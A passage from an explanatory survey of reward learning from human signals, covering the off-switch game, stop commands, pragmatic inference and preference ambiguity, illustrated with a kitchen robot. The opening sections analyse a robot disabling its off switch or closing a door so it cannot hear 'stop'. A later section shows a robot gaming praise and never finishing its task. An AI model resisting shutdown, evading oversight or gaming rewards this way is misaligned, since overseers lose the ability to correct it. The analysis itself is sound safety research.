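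So the robot leaves the switch alone in the first two cases and disables it in the third. The dividing line is again a β of about 0.26, and this isn't a coincidence. The two moves have the same result whenever the cook would stay silent, so they differ only in the cases where the cook says "stop":

value of acting − value of letting the cook decide = P("stop") × (expected value of carrying on after "stop")

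If the robot would still choose to carry on after hearing "stop", the right-hand side is positive and the robot gains by disabling the switch. If hearing "stop" would make it choose to stop, it gains by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can therefore show that the robot has a positive incentive to keep its switch working, provided that the person is "not too irrational".

The incentive also depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot were certain that carrying on is worth +2, no signal could change that estimate. Letting a perfect cook decide would then be worth the same as acting, and letting an ordinary cook decide would be worth less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result in a model where the person sends a signal and the robot estimates their preferences from it. The robot never disables the switch if the person is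 fully rational, but if the person's rationality is bounded, it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone is not enough, since the robot with β = 0.1 was uncertain too.

### Evidence or an order

In all these models, "stop" is evidence about what the person wants. The alternative is to treat it as an order that the robot obeys regardless of what it believes about the reward.

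The numbers above are a fairly strong argument for reading "stop" as an order. Under the evidence reading, people control the robot only as long as its estimates of them are good. A mistaken β is enough to remove that control, and experience can remove it too. With β = 1, a single "stop" multiplies the odds of −4 by about 8. If the robot has cleared plates near the stove for months and now puts only a 5% probability on −4, hearing "stop" raises this to about 30%. Carrying on is still worth about +0.2, so the robot carries on. That is the right decision if the robot's model is right, but people most need a working "stop" when the model is wrong, and the robot can't detect that using the model itself.

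The argument for treating "stop" as evidence is that a robot that only obeys the order learns nothing from it, and will reach past the stove again the next evening. Obeying every "stop" also means obeying the child. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that if a robot doesn't treat being switched off as a sign that its estimate of the utility is wrong, it will have an incentive either to preserve itself or to switch itself off. They say earlier work could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

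The kitchen example has a version of this problem. Suppose the designers add a rule that the robot must halt whenever it hears "stop", but the robot otherwise maximises expected value and estimates β at 0.1. It then values an evening with the cook in the room at +0.56 and an evening with the cook out of earshot at +0.8, because it expects the cook to halt it often for no good reason. The robot would obey every "stop" it heard, but it would also have an incentive to close the kitchen door so that it couldn't hear the cook.

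The two readings are compatible, because the robot can halt as a fixed rule and also use the word as evidence about what to do next time. It would also need a rule against interfering with people's ability to say the word, since the halting rule alone gives it a reason to interfere. For a kitchen robot, where halting nearly always does little harm, this combination looks better than either reading alone. It is harder to justify for a machine that can do serious damage by halting, such as a car in fast traffic.

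### When the assumed options are wrong

For a comparison, the designer knows the options because the robot presented them. For most other signals, the designer has to guess which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, classify how this guess can be wrong. They find that the kind of error affects what reward the robot infers and how well it then performs, and that some kinds neither help nor harm in expectation.

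A small example shows why the kind of error matters. The cook lifts a hot pan with a folded towel. Under the hypothesis "prefers gloves", gloves are worth +2 and a towel +1. Under "prefers a towel", the values are swapped. Bare hands are worth −3 under both, and β is 1.

| Options the cook really had | Options the robot assumes | How much the towel should favour "prefers a towel" | How much the robot thinks it does |
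|---|---|---|---|
| Towel, bare hands (the gloves are in the wash) | Gloves, towel, bare hands | 1.01 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Gloves, towel, bare hands | Towel, bare hands | 2.7 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |

In the first row, the robot includes an option the cook didn't have. After five evenings with the gloves in the wash, it favours the hypothesis that the cook prefers towels by about 148 to 1, although the cook may well prefer gloves. In the second row, the robot leaves out an option the cook did have. It misses some evidence but doesn't draw a false conclusion, so leaving out an option is safer than inventing one, at least in this example.

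The options can also be too narrow if they leave out other kinds of signal the person could have given. If the cook could have pushed the arm aside but said "stop" instead, that choice suggests that no push would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice and test it in a grid world with a goal and some lava, where a simulated person can correct the robot or turn it off. In one layout, every correction still leads through lava, so the person turns the robot off. A learner that takes the unused corrections into account becomes more confident that lava is bad.

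The extra inference helps only if people choose between kinds of signal in this way. When the simulated person picked the kind at random, a learner that assumed a deliberate choice did much worse. Misjudging how carefully the person chose had little effect, as long as they chose with at least moderate care. Jeon and colleagues therefore suggest dropping the assumption for people who seem to choose poorly.

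### Adding signals together

If each signal depends only on the reward function and not on the other signals, the robot can multiply their likelihoods:

P(all signals | r) = P(signal 1 | r) × P(signal 2 | r) × …

With β = 0.1, each "stop" multiplies the odds of −4 by about 1.33. The robot halts only once the odds have doubled, so the cook has to say "stop" three times. But the calculation treats the three words as independent, and they usually aren't. If the cook has mistaken a cold pan for a hot one, all three come from the same mistake, and the second and third add very little evidence.

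Some kinds of signal also narrow the range of possible reward functions more than others. Larian and colleagues compared four kinds in a simulated environment, using five signals of one kind at a time. Demonstrations left the smallest range, because each one rules out many alternatives. Emergency stops left the largest, because each one provides only a comparison between a plan and a halted version of it. With unlimited signals, comparisons narrowed the range most, and stops still narrowed it least. Even unlimited feedback left some ambiguity when it all came from one environment.

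This fits an earlier experiment by Jeon and colleagues, in which the learner could choose which kind of signal to request. Demonstrations were the best choice at first, when the learner had little information, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran a broader comparison. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, mostly walking robots and highway driving:

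- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two stretches of behaviour
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which give a score to a whole group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

For each kind, the researchers trained reward models on about 10,000 pieces of feedback and then trained agents on the models' scores. The two kinds based on descriptions generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations produced better ones in a swimming task. Comparisons, the standard choice in RLHF, had no particular advantage. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward than those trained on descriptions.

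Averaging the six reward models' scores worked as well as the best single kind of signal for one walking robot, but no better than the average single kind for another. Giving more weight to the more confident models didn't reliably fix this.

The simulation computed most of the feedback directly from the true reward and took the demonstrations and corrections from agents trained on that reward. Every signal therefore referred to the right thing by design, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when the grounding is wrong. The advantage of descriptions may also be hard to reproduce with people, who would have to score thousands of groups of situations. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is difficult to collect.

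### Joining speech to a push

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that learns from a physical correction and a spoken remark together. In its main example, the driver of a semi-autonomous car turns the wheel near traffic cones, which moves the car away from the cones and out of the centre of its lane. The turn alone doesn't show whether the driver wants to avoid the cones or to leave the centre of the lane. "Stay away from the cones!" makes the reason clear, but not how far away the car should stay.

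The reward is a weighted sum of features such as distance from the cones and position in the lane. A language model reads the remark along with the effect of the push. In one step it marks which features the remark is about. In a second step it proposes a change μ to each weight and states its confidence. The system then updates each weight:

change in weight = (s × push + μ) / (Λ × s + 1)

Here "push" is how much the driver's correction changed the feature. The number s is small when the language model is confident, and Λ is large for features that the remark isn't about.

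Suppose the push changes the cone feature by +2 and the lane feature by −1 (invented numbers). With Λ = 1 for both, learning from the push alone would change the weights by +2 and −1, so the car would learn to give its lane less weight. With the remark, the cone feature might have Λ = 1, s = 0.25 and μ = 3, so its weight rises by (0.5 + 3) / 1.25 = 2.8. The lane feature might have Λ = 100, s = 4 and μ = 0, so its weight falls by only 0.01. If the driver just says "stay away!", the language model's estimate is less certain, s is larger, and the update to the cone weight stays closer to the +2 from the push alone.

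In a simulated scene with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08, compared with 0.59 for pushes alone. In a study with 15 non-expert drivers, the errors were larger and the advantage smaller:

| What the car learned from | Error with real drivers |
|---|---|
| Pushes only | 0.58 |
| Remarks only | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.46 |

The improvement over pushes alone was about a fifth with real drivers, compared with more than four fifths in that simulated scene. In simulation, remarks alone did about as well as both signals together, because the simulated remarks corresponded neatly to the car's features. Even in the remarks-only version, the language model was also given the effect of the push. Real drivers said things like "move to the right lane", which corresponds to no single feature. One driver said "coin" instead of "cone", and the system still interpreted the remark correctly,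 because the scene contained a cone and no coin.

The language model, rather than the designers, chooses which feature a remark is about, but it chooses from a list the designers wrote. The method also assumes that the model's proposed changes are right on average and that its confidence is meaningful.

### Learning from what people do themselves

People who are busy with a task give little deliberate feedback, but their actions also show what they want. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of signal in a system called PIE. A robot arm passes ingredients to a person assembling a pizza, and has to learn what order the person wants them in and how many the person wants on the table at once.

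The two kinds of signal have different options and groundings. A button press is about the robot's last action. "Good" means that this action was better than the others the robot could have taken, and "bad" means that one of the others would have been better. The person's own action, such as adding the cheese, is a choice from everything they could have done at that moment. Both kinds of signal are evidence about the same preference weights.

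Across 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the error was 0.15 with both kinds of signal, 0.25 with buttons alone and 0.24 with the person's actions alone. A wrong β for the person's actions generally made learning worse.

The trial with 21 real people was less clear. After three pizzas each, the results were:

| What the robot learned from | Error | Robot actions that conflict with the person's preferences |
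|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.01 | 47% |
| The person's actions only | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.85 | 36% |

The differences in error were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues advise caution. On conflicting actions, which matter more to the person, combining the buttons with the person's actions did slightly worse than using the actions alone. The trial therefore gives some evidence that watching people helps, but not that the buttons add much.

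PIE also assumes that people want the robot to follow the same preferences that guide their own work. This is plausible for the order of toppings, but it would be wrong for a cook who lifts pans with a towel out of habit but wants the robot to use the gloves.

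## Interpreting signals as chosen to inform

A cook alone in the kitchen may lift a hot pan with a towel out of habit. If a robot is watching to learn, the same cook may fetch oven gloves to show it how to do the job properly. A robot that takes this purpose into account can learn more from the gloves than one that treats their use as ordinary behaviour. Interpreting a signal by considering why the sender chose it over the alternatives is called **pragmatic inference**.

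Interpreting signals as chosen to inform builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), where he treated conversation as a rational, cooperative activity. Speakers try to be truthful, relevant and efficient, and listeners rely on this to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal content of the words. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard example. Alice says "I ate some of the cookies". This would be true even if she had eaten all of them, but "all" would then have been more precise, so Bob infers that some are left.

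Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, turned this reasoning into a calculation, now called the rational speech act model. It has three parts:

1. A literal listener assumes only that the message is true, and rules out the meanings that don't fit it.
2. A speaker prefers messages that lead the literal listener to the right meaning: P(message | meaning) ∝ exp(β × ln P_literal(meaning | message)).
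3. A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker's choice: P(meaning | message) ∝ P(message | meaning) × P(meaning).

The speaker's formula is the noisy-choice rule again. The reward is now how well the message informs the listener, and β is how precisely the speaker chooses.

### Three objects and three messages

John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment, works through a small example. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. She can send only one of three messages: "round", "red" or "this is not a pipe". Suppose the objects are equally likely and β is 1. The literal listener believes the following:

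| Message | Red triangle | Blue square | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Round" | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| "Red" | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| "This is not a pipe" | 33% | 33% | 33% |

With β at 1, the speaker picks messages in proportion to the numbers in the column for her object. For the triangle these are 0, 1/2 and 1/3, and dividing by their sum gives 0%, 60% and 40%:

| Alice's object | "Round" | "Red" | "This is not a pipe" |
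|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Blue square | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Red circle | 55% | 27% | 18% |

The pragmatic listener compares how often each object would have led to the message. "Red" comes from the triangle 60% of the time and from the circle 27% of the time, so the probability of the triangle is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.27), or about 69%:

| Message | Red triangle | Blue square | Red circle |
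|---|---|---|---|
| "Round" | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| "Red" | 69% | 0% | 31% |
| "This is not a pipe" | 25% | 63% | 11% |

"This is not a pipe" is true of all three objects, so the literal listener learns nothing from it. The pragmatic listener nearly doubles the probability of the blue square, because if Alice had meant either of the other two, she would usually have said something more informative.

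The inference gets stronger as the speaker gets more precise. At β = 4, Bob assigns 93% probability to the triangle when he hears "red", and 85% to the square when he hears "this is not a pipe". Wentworth's own version assumes Alice always sends the best message, so Bob is certain in every case. He also lets Bob repeat the reasoning, with Alice choosing her words for a pragmatic listener instead of a literal one, but in this example the answer doesn't change after the first round.

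When Alice and Bob reason about each other, they don't always arrive at a single code. If two messages are both true of each of two objects, either way of matching messages to objects works, as long as Alice and Bob use the same one. Wentworth's procedure starts from the literal meanings, so it can select a code only if those meanings favour one.

### A communication prior for alignment

Wentworth proposes that AI systems use a **communication prior**, the assumption that people choose their words in order to communicate. When a person says "I want X", the system would infer what somebody who chose those words probably wants, rather than take the sentence at face value. It could also treat its own source code as a message from its programmers, and detect where the program they wrote differs from the one they intended.

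This approach is attractive because the system could correct mistakes in the initial code and the initial model of the person by itself, as long as both are close enough to right. But every part of the system is open to reinterpretation, so if it starts too far from right, it has no fixed assumption to rely on.

Wentworth concedes that the idea solves basically none of the core problems of alignment by itself. The system still needs a good enough model of the person and a good enough way of pointing to human values. People don't reliably think through many levels of what their words imply, so the perfect speaker in his example is not a good enough model of them.

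In the kitchen, a robot with a poor model of how the cook chooses words can become overconfident. Suppose its arm is close to both a hot pan and a glass at the edge of the counter, and the cook is equally likely to be worried about either. "Stop" fits both worries, but "hot!" fits only the pan. The cook says "stop". A pragmatic robot reasons that a cook worried about the pan would probably have said "hot!", so it lowers the probability of the pan from 50% to 25% if β is 1, and to about 6% if β is 4. But a startled cook may shout whichever word comes first. If a cook worried about the pan says "stop" half the time, the probability should be 33%, and the robot with β = 4 is far too confident that the pan is not the problem.

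### What the wording of a request reveals

A request can show which action a person wants now and why they want it. Suppose somebody asks a booking system for "the JetBlue flight", which is the most expensive of three options. The system can't tell from the choice of flight alone whether the person likes the airline or likes expensive flights. But the person could have said "the expensive flight", so their choice of words suggests that they care about the airline.

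Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a model that uses both sources of information:

P(request | preferences) = α × P(request, to get the best flight here) + (1 − α) × P(request, to describe the preferences)

Suppose both phrases would work equally well for getting the flight, so each has a probability of 0.5 when that is the only goal. When describing their preferences, somebody who likes JetBlue mentions JetBlue 90% of the time, and somebody who likes expensive flights mentions it 10% of the time (invented numbers). With α = 0.5, the request has a probability of 0.7 if the person likes JetBlue and 0.3 if they like expensive flights, so the system leans towards JetBlue without ruling out the alternative.

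Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 requests from people playing a game in pairs. One player received hidden preferences over eight features of flights, such as price and airline, and described the flight they wanted. The other had to book it. In later rounds with new flights, the assistant could guess or ask for another request, and earned more by guessing correctly without help. The researchers then tested how often the preferences a system had inferred picked out the best of three new flights:

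| What the system used | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Only which flight the request referred to | 52.8% |
| Only the wording as a description of preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Chance is 33%, and a system with perfect knowledge of three of the eight preferences would score about 60%. Most of the improvement over the traditional approach came from using the wording, and combining the two approaches added only 1.3 points more. A system that knew which source to trust in each round would have reached 62.9%. Knowing this is hard in practice, because someone who asks for "the cheap JetBlue flight" may like JetBlue or may just be identifying the flight. The test used the 91 games in which the players communicated best, so ordinary requests would probably be harder.

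### Instructions and descriptions

Speakers say different things depending on how far ahead they are thinking. Sumers and colleagues consider a guide advising tourists on which mushrooms to pick. The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "spotted mushrooms are worth +1". The instruction is ideal for the patch in front of the tourists but often useless at the next one, where that mushroom may not grow, while the description still applies.

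In their model, the speaker maximises the listener's reward instead of the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. If the tourist will visit H patches, only the first of which the guide can see, the value of a message is

(1/H) × reward at this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward at future patches

The researchers tested this with 99 people, who each advised 28 tourists and produced 2,772 messages. The tourists visited one visible patch and then zero, one or three unknown ones. As the model predicts, people mostly gave instructions when there was only one patch and descriptions when there were more.

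The researchers then fed the messages to several simulated listeners. The literal listener follows an instruction if it can and otherwise picks at random. The pragmatic listeners infer what the guide must value to have chosen that message. The table gives the average reward each would earn at future patches, where perfect choices would earn 1.75:

| Listener | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
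| Pragmatic, assumes the guide is thinking of one patch | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, assumes the guide is thinking of four patches | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true number | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number from the message | 0.94 |

The last listener treats an instruction as a sign that the guide is thinking only of the present patch, so it generalises cautiously. It did slightly better than the listener that knew the true number of patches, which suggests that people didn't always follow the model even when the experiment fixed that number.

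People also departed from the model. A speaker who cares only about the listener's reward would exaggerate, for example by saying that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1, but participants regularly chose the true statement even though the false one would have earned more. A learner could therefore draw stronger conclusions from what people say than this model allows.

All these listeners already knew what "spotted" refers to. Sumers and colleagues leave learning such groundings to later work.

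### Praise and blame as messages

Rewards and punishments can also be messages, as Ho and colleagues found in their 2019 paper, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. Sumers and colleagues cite this paper as a reason it is difficult to let people supply a learner's reward signal directly.

A learner that maximises praise can learn to avoid finishing its task. For example, the robot has to carry the gloves three steps to the cook, who says "good" (+1) after each step in the right direction and a mild "no" (−0.5) after each step back. If the robot delivers the gloves, it gets +3 in total and the praise stops. If it steps forward and back instead, it gets +0.5 per round trip. After seven round trips it has +3.5, more than it would get for delivering the gloves, and it can continue for as long as the cook keeps responding.

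The cook's praise meant "that step was right", and a robot that understands this has no reason to collect more of it. It would infer from the praise that the cook wants the gloves, and deliver them. The numbers +1 and −0.5 cause trouble only when the robot treats them as the goal instead of as evidence of what the cook wants.

### Pointing and one-word warnings

Someone at a table exclaims "the glass!", and the person opposite moves her glass away from the edge. The same words could also have referred to a pair of glasses or been a request for a drink. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls such signals overloaded because each has many possible meanings.

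Their model, the **Imagined We**, adds the costs of acting to pragmatic inference. Each partner imagines a single agent directing both of them towards a shared goal, using only what both of them know. A signal is useful to the extent that it leads to better joint action:

value of a signal = Σ P(action | signal) × value of the action for the true goal, summed over actions

Suppose the kitchen has two pairs of gloves. One is one step from the cook and five from the robot, and the other is six steps from the cook and two from the robot. Getting the right pair is worth 8, and each step subtracts 1. The cook calls "gloves!", which fits both pairs. If the cook wanted the near pair, fetching it would be worth 7 and asking the robot would be worth only 3. If the cook wanted the far pair, fetching it would be worth 2 and asking would be worth 6. So the robot can infer from the call that the cook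 wants the far pair.

Young children seem to reason this way. In an experiment by Grosse, Moll and Tomasello (2010), which Stacy and colleagues describe, an adult made an ambiguous request. Two identical objects were equally far from the child, but one was close to the adult. Children brought the object farther from the adult more often when the adult's hands were free than when they were full, since an adult with free hands could have reached the closer one.

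Stacy and colleagues tested their model, the Imagined We, in simulations where one agent knew which object was the target and could name only its colour or its shape. With nine objects, the Imagined We achieved 71.5% of the best possible result, compared with 19.4% for a version that weighed costs but did no pragmatic reasoning. A rational speech act model whose listener ignored the costs achieved 3.7%, mostly because its speaker judged that asking was hopeless and gave up. The simplest form of the Imagined We also did better than a version of the ordinary speech act model that had an extra level of reasoning about the other agent. The simulations show that costs can resolve a great deal of ambiguity, but not how often people rely on them, because no people took part and both partners always used the same model.

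Pointing can be overloaded in the same way. Even if a robot already knows where the pan is, it can learn from the cook's pointing that the cook thinks the pan matters to what the robot is about to do. *Overloaded Communication as Paternalistic Helping* builds on the same idea by combining the rational speech act model with a model of the partners' beliefs and plans, so that the interpretation of a signal depends on what is at stake in the task.

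### How well current models follow a pointing finger

Before a robot can work out why the cook is pointing, it has to identify what the cook is pointing at. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, using pictures from the point of view of the person pointing, as smart glasses would record them. The test included questions like "How do I use this?", which make sense only with the gesture. Most of the pictures came from simulated rooms. For the rest, eight volunteers walked around shops, flats, streets and zoos, pointed at things and named them.

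| | Simulated scenes | Real scenes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 31% | 29% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 55% | 67% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 72% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58% | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B after training on simulated pointing | 82% | 72% | 78% |
| People | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Li and colleagues examined 400 mistakes by two models. Most often, the models chose something right next to the finger or ignored the gesture in favour of a conspicuous object. In one picture, a user pointed at a white jacket but the finger appeared closer to a brown one, and the models answered about the brown one. Mentioning the gesture in the question didn't necessarily help. In simulated scenes, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on questions that mentioned "the object I am pointing at" and 60% on questions that just said "this".

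Newer models may do better than these. In the simulated scenes, the software aims the finger at a chosen object and discards the picture if anything is in the way. The line of the finger therefore determines the answer, so these scenes test a narrower skill than understanding what a person means. Only the real scenes include a person who meant something by the gesture, and training on simulated pointing helped much less there.

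Other systems avoid part of the problem. *DeicticVLA* (2026) describes a robot controller that accepts words, gestures or both, but its gestures are clicks on an image, which a separate program converts into the outline of an object. *Beyond Language* (2026) gives models a phrase such as "this object" together with a box marking the hand in the picture, so the models don't have to find the hand themselves.

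There is less evidence on the words that go with pointing. According to *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers have hardly tested whether these models can use "this" and "that" for near and far objects. The paper also cites a 2024 benchmark of pragmatic reasoning on which almost all the language models did worse than people. The benchmark's creators attributed this to weak pragmatic reasoning rather than a lack of world knowledge. The models they tested are now several generations old.

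### Why the person has a reason to teach

Pragmatic inference assumes that the person wants the learner to understand. **Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning** (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) derives this assumption from a game in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The game is in effect a Markov decision process with two players and a starting belief about the reward function.

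Because the person and the robot receive the same reward, the person gains whenever the robot learns more about the reward function. An action that would be wasteful for a person acting alone can therefore be worthwhile. If fetching the gloves lowers the reward by 1 today but prevents a robot mistake that would lower it by 5 tomorrow, the cook should fetch them. The robot should expect this and infer more about the reward function from the cook's choice.

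Milli (2022) points out in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* that a robot in such a game still needs a signal model. The game gives the person a reason to teach, but real people may not notice that reason or may be too busy to act on it.

### When the learner wrongly expects teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer if the robot doesn't know whether a person is teaching. A literal person does what is best for the task, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will inform a literal robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

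In their example, a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person takes either route equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it concludes that grass is forbidden with probability 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is too strong a conclusion if the person was only walking home. A robot that wrongly assumes a teacher is literal will be less confident than it should be, but it will still favor the right answer.

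Milli and Dragan prove that the literal robot's mistake is never the worse of the two, in any game where the players share a payoff. Write U(person, robot) for the payoff:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

Each step follows from a definition. The pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot can't improve the result. The pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, because their teaching is designed for a literal robot. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't improve the result either. So a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

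They tested this on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. One condition asked people only to score points. In the other, they also earned whatever another person scored after watching them. People in this second condition visited more of the safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles to show that they were safe.

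The simulated robots then guessed the reward function from the recorded paths. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. The theorem also predicts that the pedagogic robot will do better than the literal robot when people are teaching, but the literal robot did slightly better, although the difference was not statistically significant.

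The gap must come from differences between real teachers and the model, because the pedagogic robot outperformed the literal one when the researchers simulated teachers from the model. Part of the explanation is that people varied, and the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of those in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

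### Better predictions can give worse inferences

Giving the robot a more accurate model of teachers does not always help it infer the reward. Milli and Dragan modelled teachers' behaviour as a mixture of literal and pedagogic. The mixture predicted people's actions far better than either model alone, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve.

They show how this can happen with nine observations. A person wants A or B and sends one of three signals. The person wants A three times and sends signals 1, 1 and 2. They want B six times and send signal 2 twice and signal 3 four times. Two models differ only in what they expect from somebody who wants B:

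| | Signal 2, if the person wants B | Signal 3, if the person wants B | Probability of all nine signals | Probability of all nine wants, given the signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.0033 | 0.125 |
| Model 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.0008 | 0.148 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly and predicts the signals four times as well, but Model 2 infers the person's wants better. (The paper gives a value for Model 2 that works out at 0.099, which would reverse the result. It seems to count signal 2 once too often, and the corrected value supports the claim.)

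The example depends on both models also wrongly assuming that A and B are equally likely. The person wanted B twice as often, and Model 2's mistake about the signals happens to compensate for this error. With the right starting probabilities, Model 1 would do exactly as well as Model 2. So improving one part of a signal model is safe only if the other parts are roughly right, and a designer can't confirm that they are by checking how well the model predicts signals.

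### How far the literal assumption is safe

Every pragmatic listener in the mushroom experiment did better than the literal one, which seems to conflict with Milli and Dragan's result, but the two studies use "literal" differently. Milli and Dragan's literal robot infers a reward function from what people do, whereas the literal listener of Sumers and colleagues only obeys an instruction and learns nothing general from it. The closest match to Milli and Dragan's robot is the listener that assumes the guide is thinking only of the present patch. It scored 0.83, compared with 0.91 for the listener that assumed four patches, so the more cautious assumption lowered the score in that experiment. However, the participants had agreed to act as guides and chose from a menu of helpful messages, which made them much more reliable teachers than someone busy with a task, such as a cook in a hurry.

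The theorem also covers only people who teach as if the robot were literal. People who expect the robot to take hints may send signals that a literal robot misreads. In the simulations by Stacy and colleagues, the worst pairing was a speaker who reasoned about a sophisticated listener and a listener who took the signals literally. After a year with a pragmatic robot, a household may say "stop" for everything except heat, because "hot!" covers that. If the manufacturer then installs a literal robot as the safer choice, it won't be able to tell whether the next "stop" refers to the hot pan or the glass.

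## Separating what a person wants from what they believe and get wrong

The robot reaches for a pan that went cold an hour ago, and the cook shouts "hot!". The cook may want nobody to get burned and wrongly believe the pan is hot. Or the cook may know the pan is cold and want the robot to leave cold pans alone too. The shout fits both explanations, although a human helper would assume the first without thinking. Observing the cook further can't settle questions like this unless the learner assumes something about how people's wants and beliefs lead to their actions.

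### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a **planner** p. The planner maps a reward function to behaviour, so it includes everything about how well or badly the person pursues R, including their biases. A learner that knows the person's behaviour π looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

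Suppose a cook always puts on gloves to lift a hot pan and lifts cold pans with bare hands. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function | Why the cook puts on the gloves |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | R: burns are bad | To avoid a burn |
| Picks the worst option | −R: burns are good | The cook would like a burn but always picks the option they like least |
| Follows the habit "gloves if hot", whatever the reward | 0 for everything | No reason |

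The pairs predict the same behavior from the cook in every situation, so more recordings can't show which pair is right. In this respect the problem is worse than the usual ambiguity in IRL, which often shrinks when the learner sees the same person in new surroundings.

A robot built to help would act very differently under each pair. It would keep hot pans away from the cook's hands under R and pass them over under −R, and with a reward of 0 it would have no reason to do anything. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the cook's behaviour.

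The noisy-choice rule avoids this problem only because it fixes the form of the planner in advance. Even then, exp(β × reward) stays the same if β and the reward both change sign. A learner that estimates β along with the reward therefore can't tell a cook who dislikes burns and tends to avoid them from one who wants burns but tends to choose against their own wishes. Designers rule out the second cook by requiring β to be positive, which is sensible but isn't something the learner could infer from observing the cook.

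### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

When several theories fit the data equally well, people usually prefer the simplest, and a cook who always picks the worst option sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. They measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Let (p, R) be the pair that a sensible observer would give for the cook. The proof then takes three steps:

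1. A short program can run p on R and output the behaviour, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a.
2. Another short program can turn π into a planner that ignores its reward function and always returns π, then pair it with a reward of 0. So K(habit, 0) ≤ K(π) + b.
3. Together these give K(habit, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

For the anti-rational pair, the program only has to add two minus signs, which lengthens it by another small constant. The constants depend on the programming language but not on the cook. In an ordinary language they are a few lines of code, while a full description of how a person behaves would be enormous. The habit pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the sensible one. Someone could design a language that gives the sensible pair a one-character name, but only if they already knew the pair.

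Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is probably much more complex than the habit pair. The habit pair only describes what the cook does, while the sensible pair must also classify each act as a preference or a mistake and specify how large the mistake is. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number can change what people will pay for something, and a full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures disagree about what counts as a mistake, and one person's view can change over time, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine the answer. If the sensible pair is more complex, a learner that prefers simple explanations will wrongly favour the habit pair.

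### The assumptions people share

Yet people infer each other's wishes all the time, and their inferences agree far more than chance would predict. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share **normative assumptions** (beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational) that they can't have learned from observation alone.

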